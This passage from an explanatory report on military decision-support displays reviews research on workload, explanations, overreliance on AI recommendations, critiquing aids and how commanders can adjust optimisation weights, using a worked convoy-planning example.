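Twenty-two people tried both views. Half started with the List View and half with the Model View, and most people in both groups preferred whichever they used second. If everyone had used them in the same order, the researchers might have picked the wrong winner. Participants also rated statements from 1 to 10, and Fouse and colleagues single out three results:

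| Statement | List View | Model View | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task was easy to complete | 8.32 | 7.45 | 0.031 |
| I accurately assessed the plans presented | 6.82 | 8.09 | 0.076 |
| I could use the system successfully | 8.18 | 9.32 | 0.107 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two views were equal. Only the first result falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants rated 13 statements, and if the ratings were independent, the chance of at least one such result by luck would be about 49%. The ratings therefore don't show that either view is better. They also measure confidence, not the quality of the chosen plan.

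The Model View was good for narrowing down the plans and for simple questions, such as which plan covered the shortest distance. The List View was better for comparing two or three similar plans and for harder questions, such as how to recover if the launch equipment failed. Participants wanted to pick the best two or three plans and then study those closely. Several went back and forth between the views, and Fouse and colleagues concluded that switching took effort because people had to remember what they had just seen.

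Their proposed redesign puts the table of figures, the map and the equipment on one screen. For the convoy, selecting D's line on the chart would also highlight the south track on the map and show when the trucks would reach each point. Selecting one of A's failed runs would show where on the north road the ambush happened, so an officer would know where to send the drone.

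## How can the display spare attention under time pressure?

Software can produce a convoy plan in seconds, but before using it the commander still has to find the details, such as when the trucks would reach the river, and compare the plan with the others. The commander also has to check that the plan would work, which requires that the trucks exist, the ground will bear them and the road is open. A display can make one of these tasks easier and another harder. For example, a clean chart with three lines makes plans easy to compare, but anyone who wants to check one has to look for the details.

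The experiments described so far dealt mostly with finding and comparing. For example, the Air Force participants hovered to find hidden options, and LADON's users switched between views. Researchers have studied checking much less, although it may well take the longest for a real plan.

### Measuring workload

Workload, or cognitive load, is the demand a task makes on someone's attention. Researchers often measure it with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they did, and how much effort and frustration it involved. The questionnaire is cheap and suits nearly any task. But people answer from memory, and ratings for a whole task can't show whether the effort went into finding, comparing or checking information.

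Response time is easy to record, but a fast choice doesn't necessarily mean the display worked well. Someone may choose a plan in ten seconds because the display was clear or because they gave up reading it.

Eye trackers record where people look and how wide their pupils are. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light, so a darker screen can be mistaken for a harder task. Where someone looks doesn't show whether they understood what they saw. A headquarters would learn most from realistic simulations, but Yu and Rowan, who studied naval decision aids, warn that these can make both questionnaires and bodily measures less sensitive, because the demands vary so much and there is so much to see and hear.

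None of these measures shows whether the person chose well. A display that led commanders to skip every check would probably produce low workload scores.

### Choosing a ship's route

*Experimental Validation of a Multi-objective Planning Decision Support System for Ship Routing* (Macesker et al., 2023) reports two experiments in which people chose between routes that a planning program had generated. The first compared several forms of graphical support, and the second varied the time pressure. A mix of tables and graphics reduced cognitive load, provided people had enough time to decide.

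Uziel (2020), in *AI-Augmented Decision Support Systems*, describes what appears to be the first of these experiments in detail. Uziel, a US Marine Corps major, recruited 40 students at the Naval Postgraduate School, most of them from the Marine Corps or Navy. Each person used one of three displays to choose routes in 60 scenarios:

- The basic display had a rough map above a table of figures for each route.
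- The middle display added curves showing the chances of high fuel use or bad weather.
- The full display also had a scatter plot of fuel against distance. People clicked on groups of similar routes in the plot to bring up their figures.

| Display | Average time per choice | Average pupil width | Share of looks at the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 seconds | 3.45 mm | 78% |
| Middle | 26 seconds | 3.22 mm | 68% |
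| Full | 39 seconds | 3.61 mm | 50% |

Uziel preferred the middle display. People were clearly slower with the full display, though some of the delay may have come from having to click on the plot before seeing any figures. The 4-second gap between the basic and middle displays could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Comparisons with the basic display are also hard to interpret because the other two used an algorithm that took the weather into account, so their routes differed as well as their layout.

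The pupil measurements are weaker evidence than they appear. Different people used each display, and Uziel compared the raw widths instead of changes from each person's normal width. The statistical test treated more than 100,000 measurements as independent, although they came from at most 40 people. The differences could reflect who was in each group. Uziel also had no way to score the routes people chose, so the fastest display may not have led to the best choices.

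People worked mainly from the table, which got more looks and clicks than anything else on every display. The probability curves got 12% to 14% of looks and almost no clicks. This fits the finding about time pressure, since people need time to relate a chart to the figures beside it. For a very quick decision, a short table with the charts a click away may be safer.

Uziel also varied how different the routes were. People took 25 seconds to choose when the routes' fuel use lay within one standard deviation of the average, compared with 39 seconds when the routes covered the whole range. Uziel suggests showing only the narrower range by default, but saving 14 seconds does not justify hiding the other options. The same filter, applied to the economy ratings of the six convoys, would keep the three north-road plans and the south track (D) but remove the river crossing (E) because it is unusually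 economical.

### Rules of thumb

People choosing from a Pareto front still have to decide which losses to accept. Macesker and colleagues described their participants' choices as a mixture of common rules of thumb, and found that people's choice of rule depended on the scenario. Here is how three simple rules would choose between convoys A, D and E:

- Take the plan with the highest rating for timeliness. This selects A.
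- Reject any plan rated below 65 on any criterion. Only D is left.
- Take the most economical plan that meets the deadline. This selects E, if the river convoy would arrive in time.

A table that people can sort by column helps with the first rule, and adjustable minimum values, like the markers in MITRE's tool, help with the second. Since people switch between the rules, a display that supports only one will sometimes get in the way.

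Macesker and colleagues also found that people gave a lot of weight to features of the situation that the planning program counted only indirectly, through its costs. For instance, a program might count high waves only as extra fuel, while a captain also worries about injuries on deck. The display should give such a feature its own column, even if the score already includes it, so that people don't have to look for it elsewhere or guess.

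### Does an explanation cost time?

A commander may also want to know why the software produced a plan. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out the US Army Research Laboratory's scheme for deciding what to show. It has three levels: what the software is doing or proposing, its reasons, and the results it predicts, including how uncertain they are. For D, the display might show:

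1. Proposal: send the convoy along the south track tonight.
2. Reason: the enemy may ambush the north road.
3. Prediction: in 100 simulated runs, this plan scored between 67 and 83.

The display doesn't have to show every level at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposal and the prediction may be enough when time is short. They expected more information to increase workload, because people would have more to read, but thought the software could offset some of the increase by doing calculations for them.

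Most experiments since then have found no increase in workload. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, gave people two plans for each of 24 missions with unmanned vehicles. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent, made the software's recommendation wrong. People performed best when they saw all three levels, and they did so without taking longer or reporting more workload.

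*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the Army's research, reports that in a replication with a slightly different screen, performance was again best with the most information and workload did not rise, but people took longer to respond. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) lists what appears to be the published version of this replication among the studies in which response times did not increase.

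Explanations saved time in the 2024 paper's experiment, in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. They had up to 25 seconds per mission to choose between two vehicles, with advice that was right 75% of the time. The fuller explanation showed which conditions, such as rain, the software had considered and how they would affect each vehicle. With it, students chose more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. The explanation probably helped because they had to combine fuel, travel time and weather anyway, and it did part of that work for them.

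Labels showing the software's confidence were less useful. Some participants saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. They relied on the advice less when confidence was lower, but this made them reject good advice as well as bad, and the label had no overall benefit. Uziel's participants had asked for a similar feature, so features that users request won't necessarily help them.

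In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, fuller explanations improved accuracy overall but did not reduce the harm from time pressure. People were less accurate and had a higher workload when they had 12 seconds to decide instead of 25.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on a set of simultaneous tasks, with software that could take over one of the tasks when it estimated that their workload was too high. Displays that showed what the software was doing and why raised the aviators' workload, made them worse at managing the tasks together, and reduced their understanding of the situation. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations on demand or only at selected moments.

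These results are compatible if the burden of an explanation depends on what else the person is doing. The explanation helped the students make their one decision, but it gave the aviators one more thing to watch. A planner comparing three convoys is much like the students. A commander who is also following a battle on the radio is closer to the aviators, and should probably see a short proposal and prediction, with the reasons available on request.

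Small details of wording can matter as much as the amount of information. The 2018 review describes an experiment in which people guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles received suggestions to change route. Some suggestions came with no reason, some with "Dense Fog ahead", and some with "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour", where the time was the age of the report. The short reason improved people's choices and made them less likely to accept suggestions uncritically. Adding the time removed the benefit, perhaps because "1 hour" could mean several things. "Fog reported at 13:10" would have been clearer.

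In a second version, where people also had information about the new route, explanations brought no clear benefit and seemed to hurt those who described themselves as prone to complacency. The 2024 paper also reports that, in two earlier studies, explanations helped people accept correct advice more than they helped them reject incorrect advice. A commander who has read a good explanation therefore still needs someone to check the plan.

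### How often will a bad plan be on the screen?

The viability rates of 97% and 70% from the Air Force's trials describe single plans. If each plan is viable with probability p, and one plan's failure has no bearing on another's, the chance that a list of n plans includes at least one bad one is:

1 − pⁿ

With three plans, this is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%, for the better tool. At 70%, it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

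| Plans on screen | 97% viable | 90% viable | 70% viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 9% | 27% | 66% |
| 4 | 11% | 34% | 76% |
| 8 | 22% | 57% | 94% |

A longer list takes more time to read and is more likely to include a plan that won't work. If each plan has a 70% chance of working, a commander looking at eight can be nearly certain that at least one won't, but can't tell which.

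Plans often fail for the same reason, which makes it more likely that all the plans shown are bad. Suppose three plans all use the north road and each would fail only if a bridge on it is down, which has a 30% chance. The chance of at least one bad plan is then 30%, compared with 66% if the plans failed independently. But the chance that all three are bad is also 30%, compared with 2.7% (0.3³). This is another reason to show A, D and E instead of A, B and C.

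The commander can save time by having a favourite plan checked first and moving to the next one only if it fails. If each check takes ten minutes, checking all three plans takes half an hour. If each plan has a 70% chance of passing, checking them in turn takes an average of 1 + 0.3 + 0.3², or 1.39, checks, which is about 14 minutes. If the chance is 97%, the average is just over ten minutes.

The real saving may be smaller, because a mistake can make a plan look attractive. For example, a route across a missing bridge looks fast if the software's data include the bridge. The favourite may therefore be less likely to work than the average plan, and discovering late that it won't work means comparing the others again.

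### Making the checks cheaper

Automatic feasibility checks are the obvious place to start, because they can remove bad plans before the commander sees them. Suppose a tool generates 1,000 plans, of which 700 are viable, and a checking program catches 90% of the bad ones without rejecting any good ones. The remaining 700 good plans and 30 bad ones are about 96% viable, and the chance that a list of three includes a bad plan drops from 66% to about 12%.

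But the remaining 30 are the hard cases. A program can easily compare a route's length with the fuel available, and the rule checker in Huang and colleagues' system makes a similar check on ammunition. But a program can't catch a problem that its rules or data leave out. If nobody has entered the cloud cover, the infrared weapon in the Air Force's trial passes every test, and a green tick labelled "feasible" would be misleading. "Fuel, distance and load checked; weather not checked" takes longer to read but shows the staff what they still need to check.

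Rules can also reject good plans. A rule that closes the south track after rain might remove plan D two days after the ground has dried. The display should show how many plans each rule has removed and let an officer open them. "Track closed by rain: 212 plans removed" takes a few seconds to read, and someone who has just driven the track can object.

Showing details on demand keeps the main screen clear, but it saves time only when people can do without most of the details. If everyone opens the same panel every time, its contents belong on the main screen. Uziel's full display required extra clicking, which is the risk with this approach. For the convoy, the arrival time and expected losses should always be visible, while each bridge's load limit can appear only when an officer asks for it.

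Marking only the differences between plans could make comparison quicker. Some of Uziel's participants wanted the program to treat one route as the default and show the others relative to it, such as "+150" nautical miles. Using A as the default, the convoy table would look like this:

| Plan | Timeliness | Force preservation | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: north road | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| D: south track by night | −20 | +30 | −5 |
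| E: river crossing | −30 | +20 | +25 |

The commander no longer has to do the subtraction, and can quickly see that D's main advantage is safety. But users suggested this format, and Uziel didn't test it. Showing only differences also makes checking harder, because a danger that all the plans share disappears from the table. If all three convoys depend on the same fuel depot, no row will show it. And "−30" doesn't show whether the river convoy would arrive before the ammunition runs out. A separate line for shared assumptions, and actual values for anything with a hard limit, would deal with both problems.

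A headquarters can also divide the checking among its staff, as it already does when it wargames plans by hand. Suppose each of the three convoys needs four checks, on fuel, enemy activity, route conditions and medical support, and each check takes two minutes. One person would need 24 minutes to do them all. Four specialists working at the same time would need six minutes, plus time to confer, and the commander could study the map while they worked.

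The display should show which checks are complete. Each plan could have four boxes, each filled in with the officer's name and the time when a check is done, so that the commander doesn't mistake an empty box for a pass. If the software changes the plan, it should clear the affected boxes. Otherwise the commander might trust a fuel check for a route that the convoy is no longer taking.

Specialists can miss a problem that depends on facts from two fields. The officer who checks the infrared weapon may know that its range is fine, and the weather officer may know that the sky is cloudy, but neither has the job of combining the two facts. One officer should therefore talk through the chosen plan from start to finish while the others listen. The staff can do this for one plan even when they don't have time to do it for three.

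## Should the aid say which option it prefers?

The designers of an aid that scores convoy plans have to decide what to tell the commander about the scores. The screen could recommend the north road (A), show several plans without marking which scored highest, or show nothing until the commander has proposed a plan.

The Air Force experiment with one, four or eight vehicles can't settle whether an aid should identify its first choice, because the screen identified the software's first choice in every condition. Studies of pilots, medical technologists and members of the public provide better evidence.

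### Four designs

The simplest design names one plan, such as "Send the convoy by the north road." This makes most sense when the decision is due in seconds, the aid is usually right, and a delay would do more harm than a second-best plan. It is also familiar, because staffs already recommend a plan to their commander, although a commander can ask a staff officer what worries they had about the plan.

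A ranked list adds a fallback if the first plan fails a check. It works best when the scores are far apart and the criteria cover nearly everything that matters. The convoy scores justify two ranks at most, with five plans tied in the first and the airlift (F) in the second. The aid could show those two ranks instead of numbering the plans from 1 to 6.

An unranked display shows the strengths and weaknesses of the north road, the south track (D) and the river crossing (E). It suits plans that differ mainly in what they sacrifice, because the commander should decide which sacrifice to accept. One plan still has to come first on the screen, and the letters A to F reveal the ranking, so the display should name the plans by route and list them in a neutral order, such as north to south.

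In the fourth design, the commander proposes a plan and the aid criticises it. This suits an experienced commander who already has a plan in mind, as Klein's firefighters did, and who has information the aid lacks.

### What an early suggestion does

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how a computer's suggestion affects people's planning. They gave 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, four flights that had run into bad weather. Ten pilots used each version of the software:

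- Sketching: pilots drew their own routes point by point on a weather map, and the computer worked out the fuel, time and best altitudes.
- On request: pilots could also ask for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain.
- Automatic: pilots had both tools, and the computer showed a suggested route at the start.

On the first flight, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it suggested. Only two of the 10 who had to sketch their own chose that route, and six stayed further from the storm. To draw a route, the sketchers had to zoom in on the point where the shorter path turned close to the storm, and some wondered aloud what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the whole route on a national map and approved it. Both routes were reasonable, so neither choice did any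 harm.

The second flight showed a drawback of working alone. Four sketchers turned south into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took 8 minutes longer. Three sketchers had never opened the wind map. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots went north.

On the third flight, the software's first suggestion was poor because it treated the weather forecast as certain and took the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms over Texas. One sketcher, three pilots in the on-request group and four in the automatic group chose that route. The four had not simply accepted the suggestion. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either other group. But several rejected the western route because of turbulence near its end, then went back to the computer's route without checking the weather along it as closely. One of them said afterwards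 that he preferred the western route.

There is strong evidence that early suggestions change what people examine, but weaker evidence that they lead to bad choices. Even if the software version made no difference, a gap as large as one pilot in ten versus four in ten would appear about 30% of the time. Only one flight tested bad advice, and every pilot reached it after two flights with good suggestions from the computer. Sketching also produced the most wasteful choice on that flight, a detour around the entire storm that used 24% more fuel than the western route.

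The fourth flight had no clear right answer. Going north saved 3 minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting that way. Ten of the 30 pilots went south for the extra margin. An aid that recommended going north would have decided how much fuel that margin was worth, and the pilots disagreed about that.

Layton and colleagues suggested having the computer show the best route of each kind, such as the best one north of the storm and the best one south of it. Pilots would then have to look at the weather to choose between them. For the convoy, the aid would show one plan per route without recommending any of them. Layton and colleagues didn't test the idea, and they warned that people might fixate on whatever set the computer offered.

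### Evidence without a verdict

The computer scientist Tim Miller would remove the recommendation altogether. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you the points for and against it. At a talk, all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence, though the names probably influenced their choice.

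Miller argues that when a machine recommends an option, people have to judge whether to trust the machine as well as judge the situation. An explanation usually helps only with the question of trust, because it gives reasons for the recommended option. A commander who doubts a recommendation to take the north road gets more reasons to take it and learns little about the possible advantages of the south track.

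Explanations are also weak protection against bad advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. An officer can quickly check that the trucks have enough fuel for the north road, but checking that no better plan exists is about as hard as planning the convoy from scratch.

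In Miller's alternative, which he calls evaluative AI or hypothesis-driven support, the aid removes unlikely options and leaves the rest unranked. The user picks one to examine, and the aid lists the evidence for and against it. A mock-up for diagnosing skin cancer cuts seven possible diagnoses to three, then shows which of the patient's signs fit each one and which don't.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this with 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The software measured how strongly each feature of a house, x, supported each price band, h:

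weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h)]

Suppose 60% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 20% of the others. Being old then has a weight of log 3 in favour of the low price band. A negative weight counts against a band. One group saw the software's answer and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for all three price bands, also without the answer.

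| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden answer | Evidence for all three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The third group also made the best judgements overall, on a measure that rewards people for being confident only when they are right. The second group did badly, probably because it is hard to use evidence without knowing what it is evidence for.

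However, the software was wrong about half the houses, which favours any design that makes people doubt it. The third group agreed with 20.6 fewer of every 100 wrong answers than the first group, but rejected 6.6 more of every 100 right ones. If those rates stayed the same for a better aid, the two effects would cancel out when the aid was wrong 24% of the time (6.6 ÷ 27.2). If it was wrong less often than that, recommending an answer would lead to fewer mistakes. The true break-even point is probably higher, because someone who rejects a wrong price band can still pick the other wrong one. The case for recommending an option is therefore good when an aid is nearly always right, but much weaker when it is wrong three times in ten.

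A machine also still influences people when it gives no verdict. When the evidence shown for one expensive house favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one, all the participants chose medium. A convoy display with five green plus signs beside the north road would effectively be a recommendation to take it.

Houses also differ from battle plans because each house had one correct price band. The formula could help with factual questions, such as whether the enemy is watching the south track, but heavy fuel use isn't evidence that an airlift is "false". For a course of action, the aid would have to list advantages and disadvantages, and the commander would still have to decide how much each matters.

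### A lower bar for saying yes

In a newer experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. The AI's answers were right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those who got only a recommendation, and they took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9. Le and colleagues may have found no such delay because their display put all the evidence on screen at once.

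Although accuracy was similar, people reached their answers differently. Benk and Miller measured how much evidence someone needed before saying yes:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is how often people said yes when the theme was there, and the false alarm rate is how often they said yes when it wasn't. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A lower c means people said yes on weaker evidence. Compared with having no AI, a recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance. People who knew more about this kind of task were better at spotting themes, but their thresholds were no different.

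Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. It may not always be harmful, because people without AI were very reluctant to say yes, and a lower threshold means fewer missed themes as well as more false ones. A commander with a lower threshold would approve more bad plans but send fewer good ones back for more work, which could be the better way to err if the base is about to run out of ammunition. However, the commander wouldn't know that the display had shifted the threshold.

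### Deciding before seeing the advice

A designer can keep the recommendation but delay it. The aid might ask for the commander's own choice first, wait 30 seconds before showing its advice, or show the advice only on request. Researchers call such features cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer.

The flight-planning research gives some support for this. *Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, reports that the software's bad suggestions appeared to do less harm when people had first explored the problem themselves. In Miller's summary of later experiments, forcing functions slightly reduced overreliance but didn't significantly improve people's overall performance.

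*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the features that most reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A headquarters that chooses its software by asking officers which version they like may therefore reject the one that best protects them from overreliance.

Forcing functions can also fail. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing functions did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Designers also can't count on high stakes to make people careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deferred more to wrong AI recommendations, though this was only a trend.

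Committing first can also make people too stubborn. Le and colleagues cite research in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to use that advice, even though the AI was more accurate. A commander who has announced a plan to other officers has even more reason to defend it, so it would be safer to note a first choice privately and call it provisional.

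### Criticising the commander's plan

A critique uses the plan the commander has already chosen. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Klein's fire commanders worked in much the same way, but here the aid would help look for that evidence.

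The best-known experiments on critiquing software involved technologists identifying antibodies in patients' blood. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who used a critiquing program with others who had no aid. The program monitored their work and pointed out possible errors. Its users made significantly fewer misdiagnoses across four cases. They also tended to do better on a case that the program's knowledge did not fully cover, the kind of case in which the flight-planning software had caused trouble. Guerlain and colleagues suggest that people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the program's comments.

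That experiment couldn't show whether a critique is better than other kinds of help. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020, reissued from the 1990s) describes a pilot study with 32 technologists that compared critiques with another kind of help. Technologists made 29% more errors when the computer completed parts of the analysis on request than when it critiqued their own work.

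Analysing a blood sample has a right answer and a sound procedure that a program can check, whereas much of a convoy plan is a matter of judgement. But a program needs less information to criticise a plan than to produce one. Given only the height of the river, for example, it can warn that the trucks won't get across. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence laboratory, recommends critiquing software for open-ended problems where nobody can give the computer all the relevant knowledge, and for users who are unwilling to give up the decision.

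### The Army's wargaming tool

The US Army has built a planning tool that starts from the staff's own plan. Schwartz, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process*, describe how it works:

1. The staff enters its own plan and a plan for the enemy.
2. The program changes something in the friendly plan, considering only changes that are relevant under military doctrine.
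3. It runs the changed plan through a combat simulation.
4. It repeats this, looking for improvements.

A graph then compares the alternatives with the commander's original plan, according to C4ISRNET, a defence news site. Users can replay any of them on a map and choose whichever they like. The tool was a proof of concept that covered mainly land operations when C4ISRNET described it in 2021.

Using the commander's plan as the baseline makes the graph easy to understand, but it can exaggerate the improvement, since the highest-scoring plans in a large search are often overrated. Rerunning the simulation on the top few plans with new random events, before showing anyone the graph, would remove most of the error that comes from chance.

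A graph of better-scoring alternatives also doesn't explain what is wrong with the commander's own plan. If the commander proposes the river crossing, the graph would show that the north road scores 4 points more. A warning that the river convoy will arrive after the ammunition runs out would be far more useful. The developers hoped to add warnings like this by marking the points where a plan could fail because vehicles arrived late or a unit ran short of fuel.

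Another drawback of starting from one plan is that small changes to a north-road convoy mostly produce other north-road convoys, so the commander might see B and C but never the south track. Hayes and colleagues watched intelligence analysts work out what an enemy might do, and found that even experts overlooked relevant possibilities. Some had fixed on an assumption and forgot to question it when the situation changed. A critic should therefore also show the best plan for each route the commander hasn't considered.

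Commanders may welcome disagreement if it starts from their own priorities. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a choice of AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. The most popular, with 40% of the choices, argued from the person's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. A commander who cares most about avoiding losses may find "you would probably lose fewer trucks on the south track" a more persuasive objection than a lower score for the route they prefer. The experiment measured only which adviser people wanted, not whether it would improve their decisions.

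### Seconds or hours

When a commander has only seconds to decide, the aid should recommend one plan and keep a second ready. Benk and Miller's participants needed nearly 50 seconds to explore the evidence about 16 words, so a commander could not do the same for three convoys in half a minute. Miller accepts recommendations for decisions people make in large numbers, and proposes his own design for rarer, more serious decisions when there is time to explore the evidence.

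A critique can also be fast if it covers only faults that would stop the plan. For example, a commander who recognises the situation may immediately order a convoy onto the north road. If the aid then displays "The bridge at kilometre 12 is down", the commander can read the warning in two seconds without comparing plans.

When the commander has several minutes to decide, it is better for the aid to show three unranked plans, each with its main advantage and main danger. Ranking them makes sense here only if the gaps between their scores are clearly larger than the errors in those scores.

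When there are hours available, the aid can use the designs in sequence. The commander or staff first sketches a plan without seeing any from the aid, which then checks it for faults. Next, the aid shows the best plan for each of the other routes, without scores. It shows the ranking last, when the officers know enough about the plans to ask why the north road is first.

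## How can a commander change what the AI is optimising?

The north road ranks first for the convoy because somebody gave timeliness half the weight. A commander who disagrees can ignore the ranking and send the trucks down the south track, but the software will keep searching for fast convoys. To get different plans, the commander has to change what the software searches for.

### Four ways to steer a search

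| Control | Example | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria weights | Count losses more and speed less | Recalculates every score |
| Hard limit | Force preservation must be at least 70 | Discards every plan below the limit |
| Fixed part | Use the river | Keeps the route and searches over departure times and escorts |
| Rejection with a reason | Not the north road: too many losses | Turns the reason into a limit, a new weight or a corrected estimate, then searches again |

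Changing a weight is almost instant if the software only re-sorts the plans it already has. But it found those plans using the old weights, and may have discarded the plans that would do best under the new weights. A new search avoids this problem but takes longer, about seven and a half minutes for the Swedish battalion program with ten platoons.

A hard limit discards plans however narrowly they miss it. A minimum of 61 for force preservation removes A (60) and keeps C (61), although nobody could tell their real losses apart. Limits can also rule out every plan. For example, no convoy scores at least 75 for timeliness and at least 65 for force preservation. The display should then show which changes would admit a plan. Lowering the timeliness limit to 70 lets in D, and lowering the force preservation limit to 62 instead lets in B. Jeffries and Brodsky (2017), in *Composite Alternative Pareto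 Optimal Recommender System (CAPORS)*, propose a similar step for recommendation software. If the user asks for a better option instead of accepting one, the program searches again with relaxed constraints.

When a commander fixes part of a plan, the program has fewer plans to search. Fixing four of the Swedish program's sixteen platoons cuts the number of possible plans from about two billion billion to about 57 trillion. Schubert and colleagues leave open whether their program could also reuse partial results when a plan changes during a battle. The display can show how much fixing a part lowers the score by comparing the best score with and without it. For example, requiring the convoy to take the south track lowers its best score by 2 points.

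Rejecting a plan with a reason is the most natural control and the easiest for software to misread. Suppose a commander rejects the north road because of "too many losses". The software could respond in any of these ways:

- set a limit of 70 on force preservation
- move 0.05 of the weight from timeliness to force preservation
- lower its force preservation rating for the north road by 10 points

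Whether the software sets a limit, changes the weight or changes the rating, it puts the south track (D) first, and the commander is satisfied. Then rain closes the south track. If the software set a limit, it now offers the river crossing (E). If it changed the weight or the rating, it goes back to the north road, which the commander has just rejected.

The commander therefore needs to see how the software understood the reason. *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance* (2024) describes a system in which a language model first restates each comment as a plain-language constraint on named objects in the plan, then translates it into the planner's formal language. The plain version is short enough for a commander to check. Another useful safeguard appears in *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a planner for spacecraft that instructs its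 language model to extract only what the operator stated and leave everything else blank.

Some reasons are preferences that a good enough plan may override. *GRASP* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026), a general planning system, keeps separate lists of hard constraints, which every valid plan must meet, and soft guidelines, which a valid plan may break. A convoy aid could ask the commander whether "too many losses" is a hard constraint or a soft guideline.

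### Where the lead changes hands

A display can also work out how far a weight would have to move before another plan takes the lead. Let x be the amount of weight that the commander moves from timeliness to force preservation. The scores of A and D become:

A: 90 × (0.5 − x) + 60 × (0.3 + x) + 70 × 0.2 = 77 − 30x

D: 70 × (0.5 − x) + 90 × (0.3 + x) + 65 × 0.2 = 75 + 20x

They are equal when 50x = 2, so D overtakes A at x = 0.04. Timeliness then has a weight of 0.46 instead of 0.50, and force preservation has 0.34 instead of 0.30. The same calculation works for every other shift between two criteria:

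| Weight moves from | To | New leader | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | Force preservation | D: south track | 0.04 |
| Economy | Force preservation | D: south track | 0.06 |
| Timeliness | Economy | E: river crossing | 0.07 |
| Force preservation | Timeliness or economy | None: A stays first | – |
| Economy | Timeliness | None: A stays first | – |

This is more useful than a bare rank because it shows the commander what the ranking depends on. The screen could print "North road leads. South track leads if losses count slightly more" instead of "1. North road". Real units would be better still. If D arrives four hours later than A but loses three fewer trucks, the screen could display "Would you wait four hours to save three trucks?", which a commander can answer without thinking about weights.

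The switching point of 0.04 is uncertain. The gap between A and D has a standard error of 4.24 points. Dividing that by 50 gives the switching point a standard error of about 0.085, roughly twice its value. D may already be ahead, so "too close to call" would be a better message than "0.04".

Weights also can't bring every good plan to the top. No set of weights puts B or C first, although both are on the Pareto front. B beats A only when force preservation has more weight than timeliness, but then D or E beats B. A commander who wants B has to use limits instead, such as at least 80 for timeliness and at least 62 for force preservation.

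### Putting numbers on intent

People usually explain what they want in words, so software needs some way of getting weights from them. Five common methods are:

- Direct: divide the weight between the criteria, for example 50%, 30% and 20%.
- Swing: imagine a plan that is the worst on everything. Give 100 to the criterion you would most like to raise from worst to best, and rate the other improvements against it.
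- SMART: give the least important criterion 10 points, and the others more in proportion.
- SMARTER: only rank the criteria. A formula then supplies the weights, which for three criteria are always 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.
- AHP (analytic hierarchy process): compare the criteria two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other.

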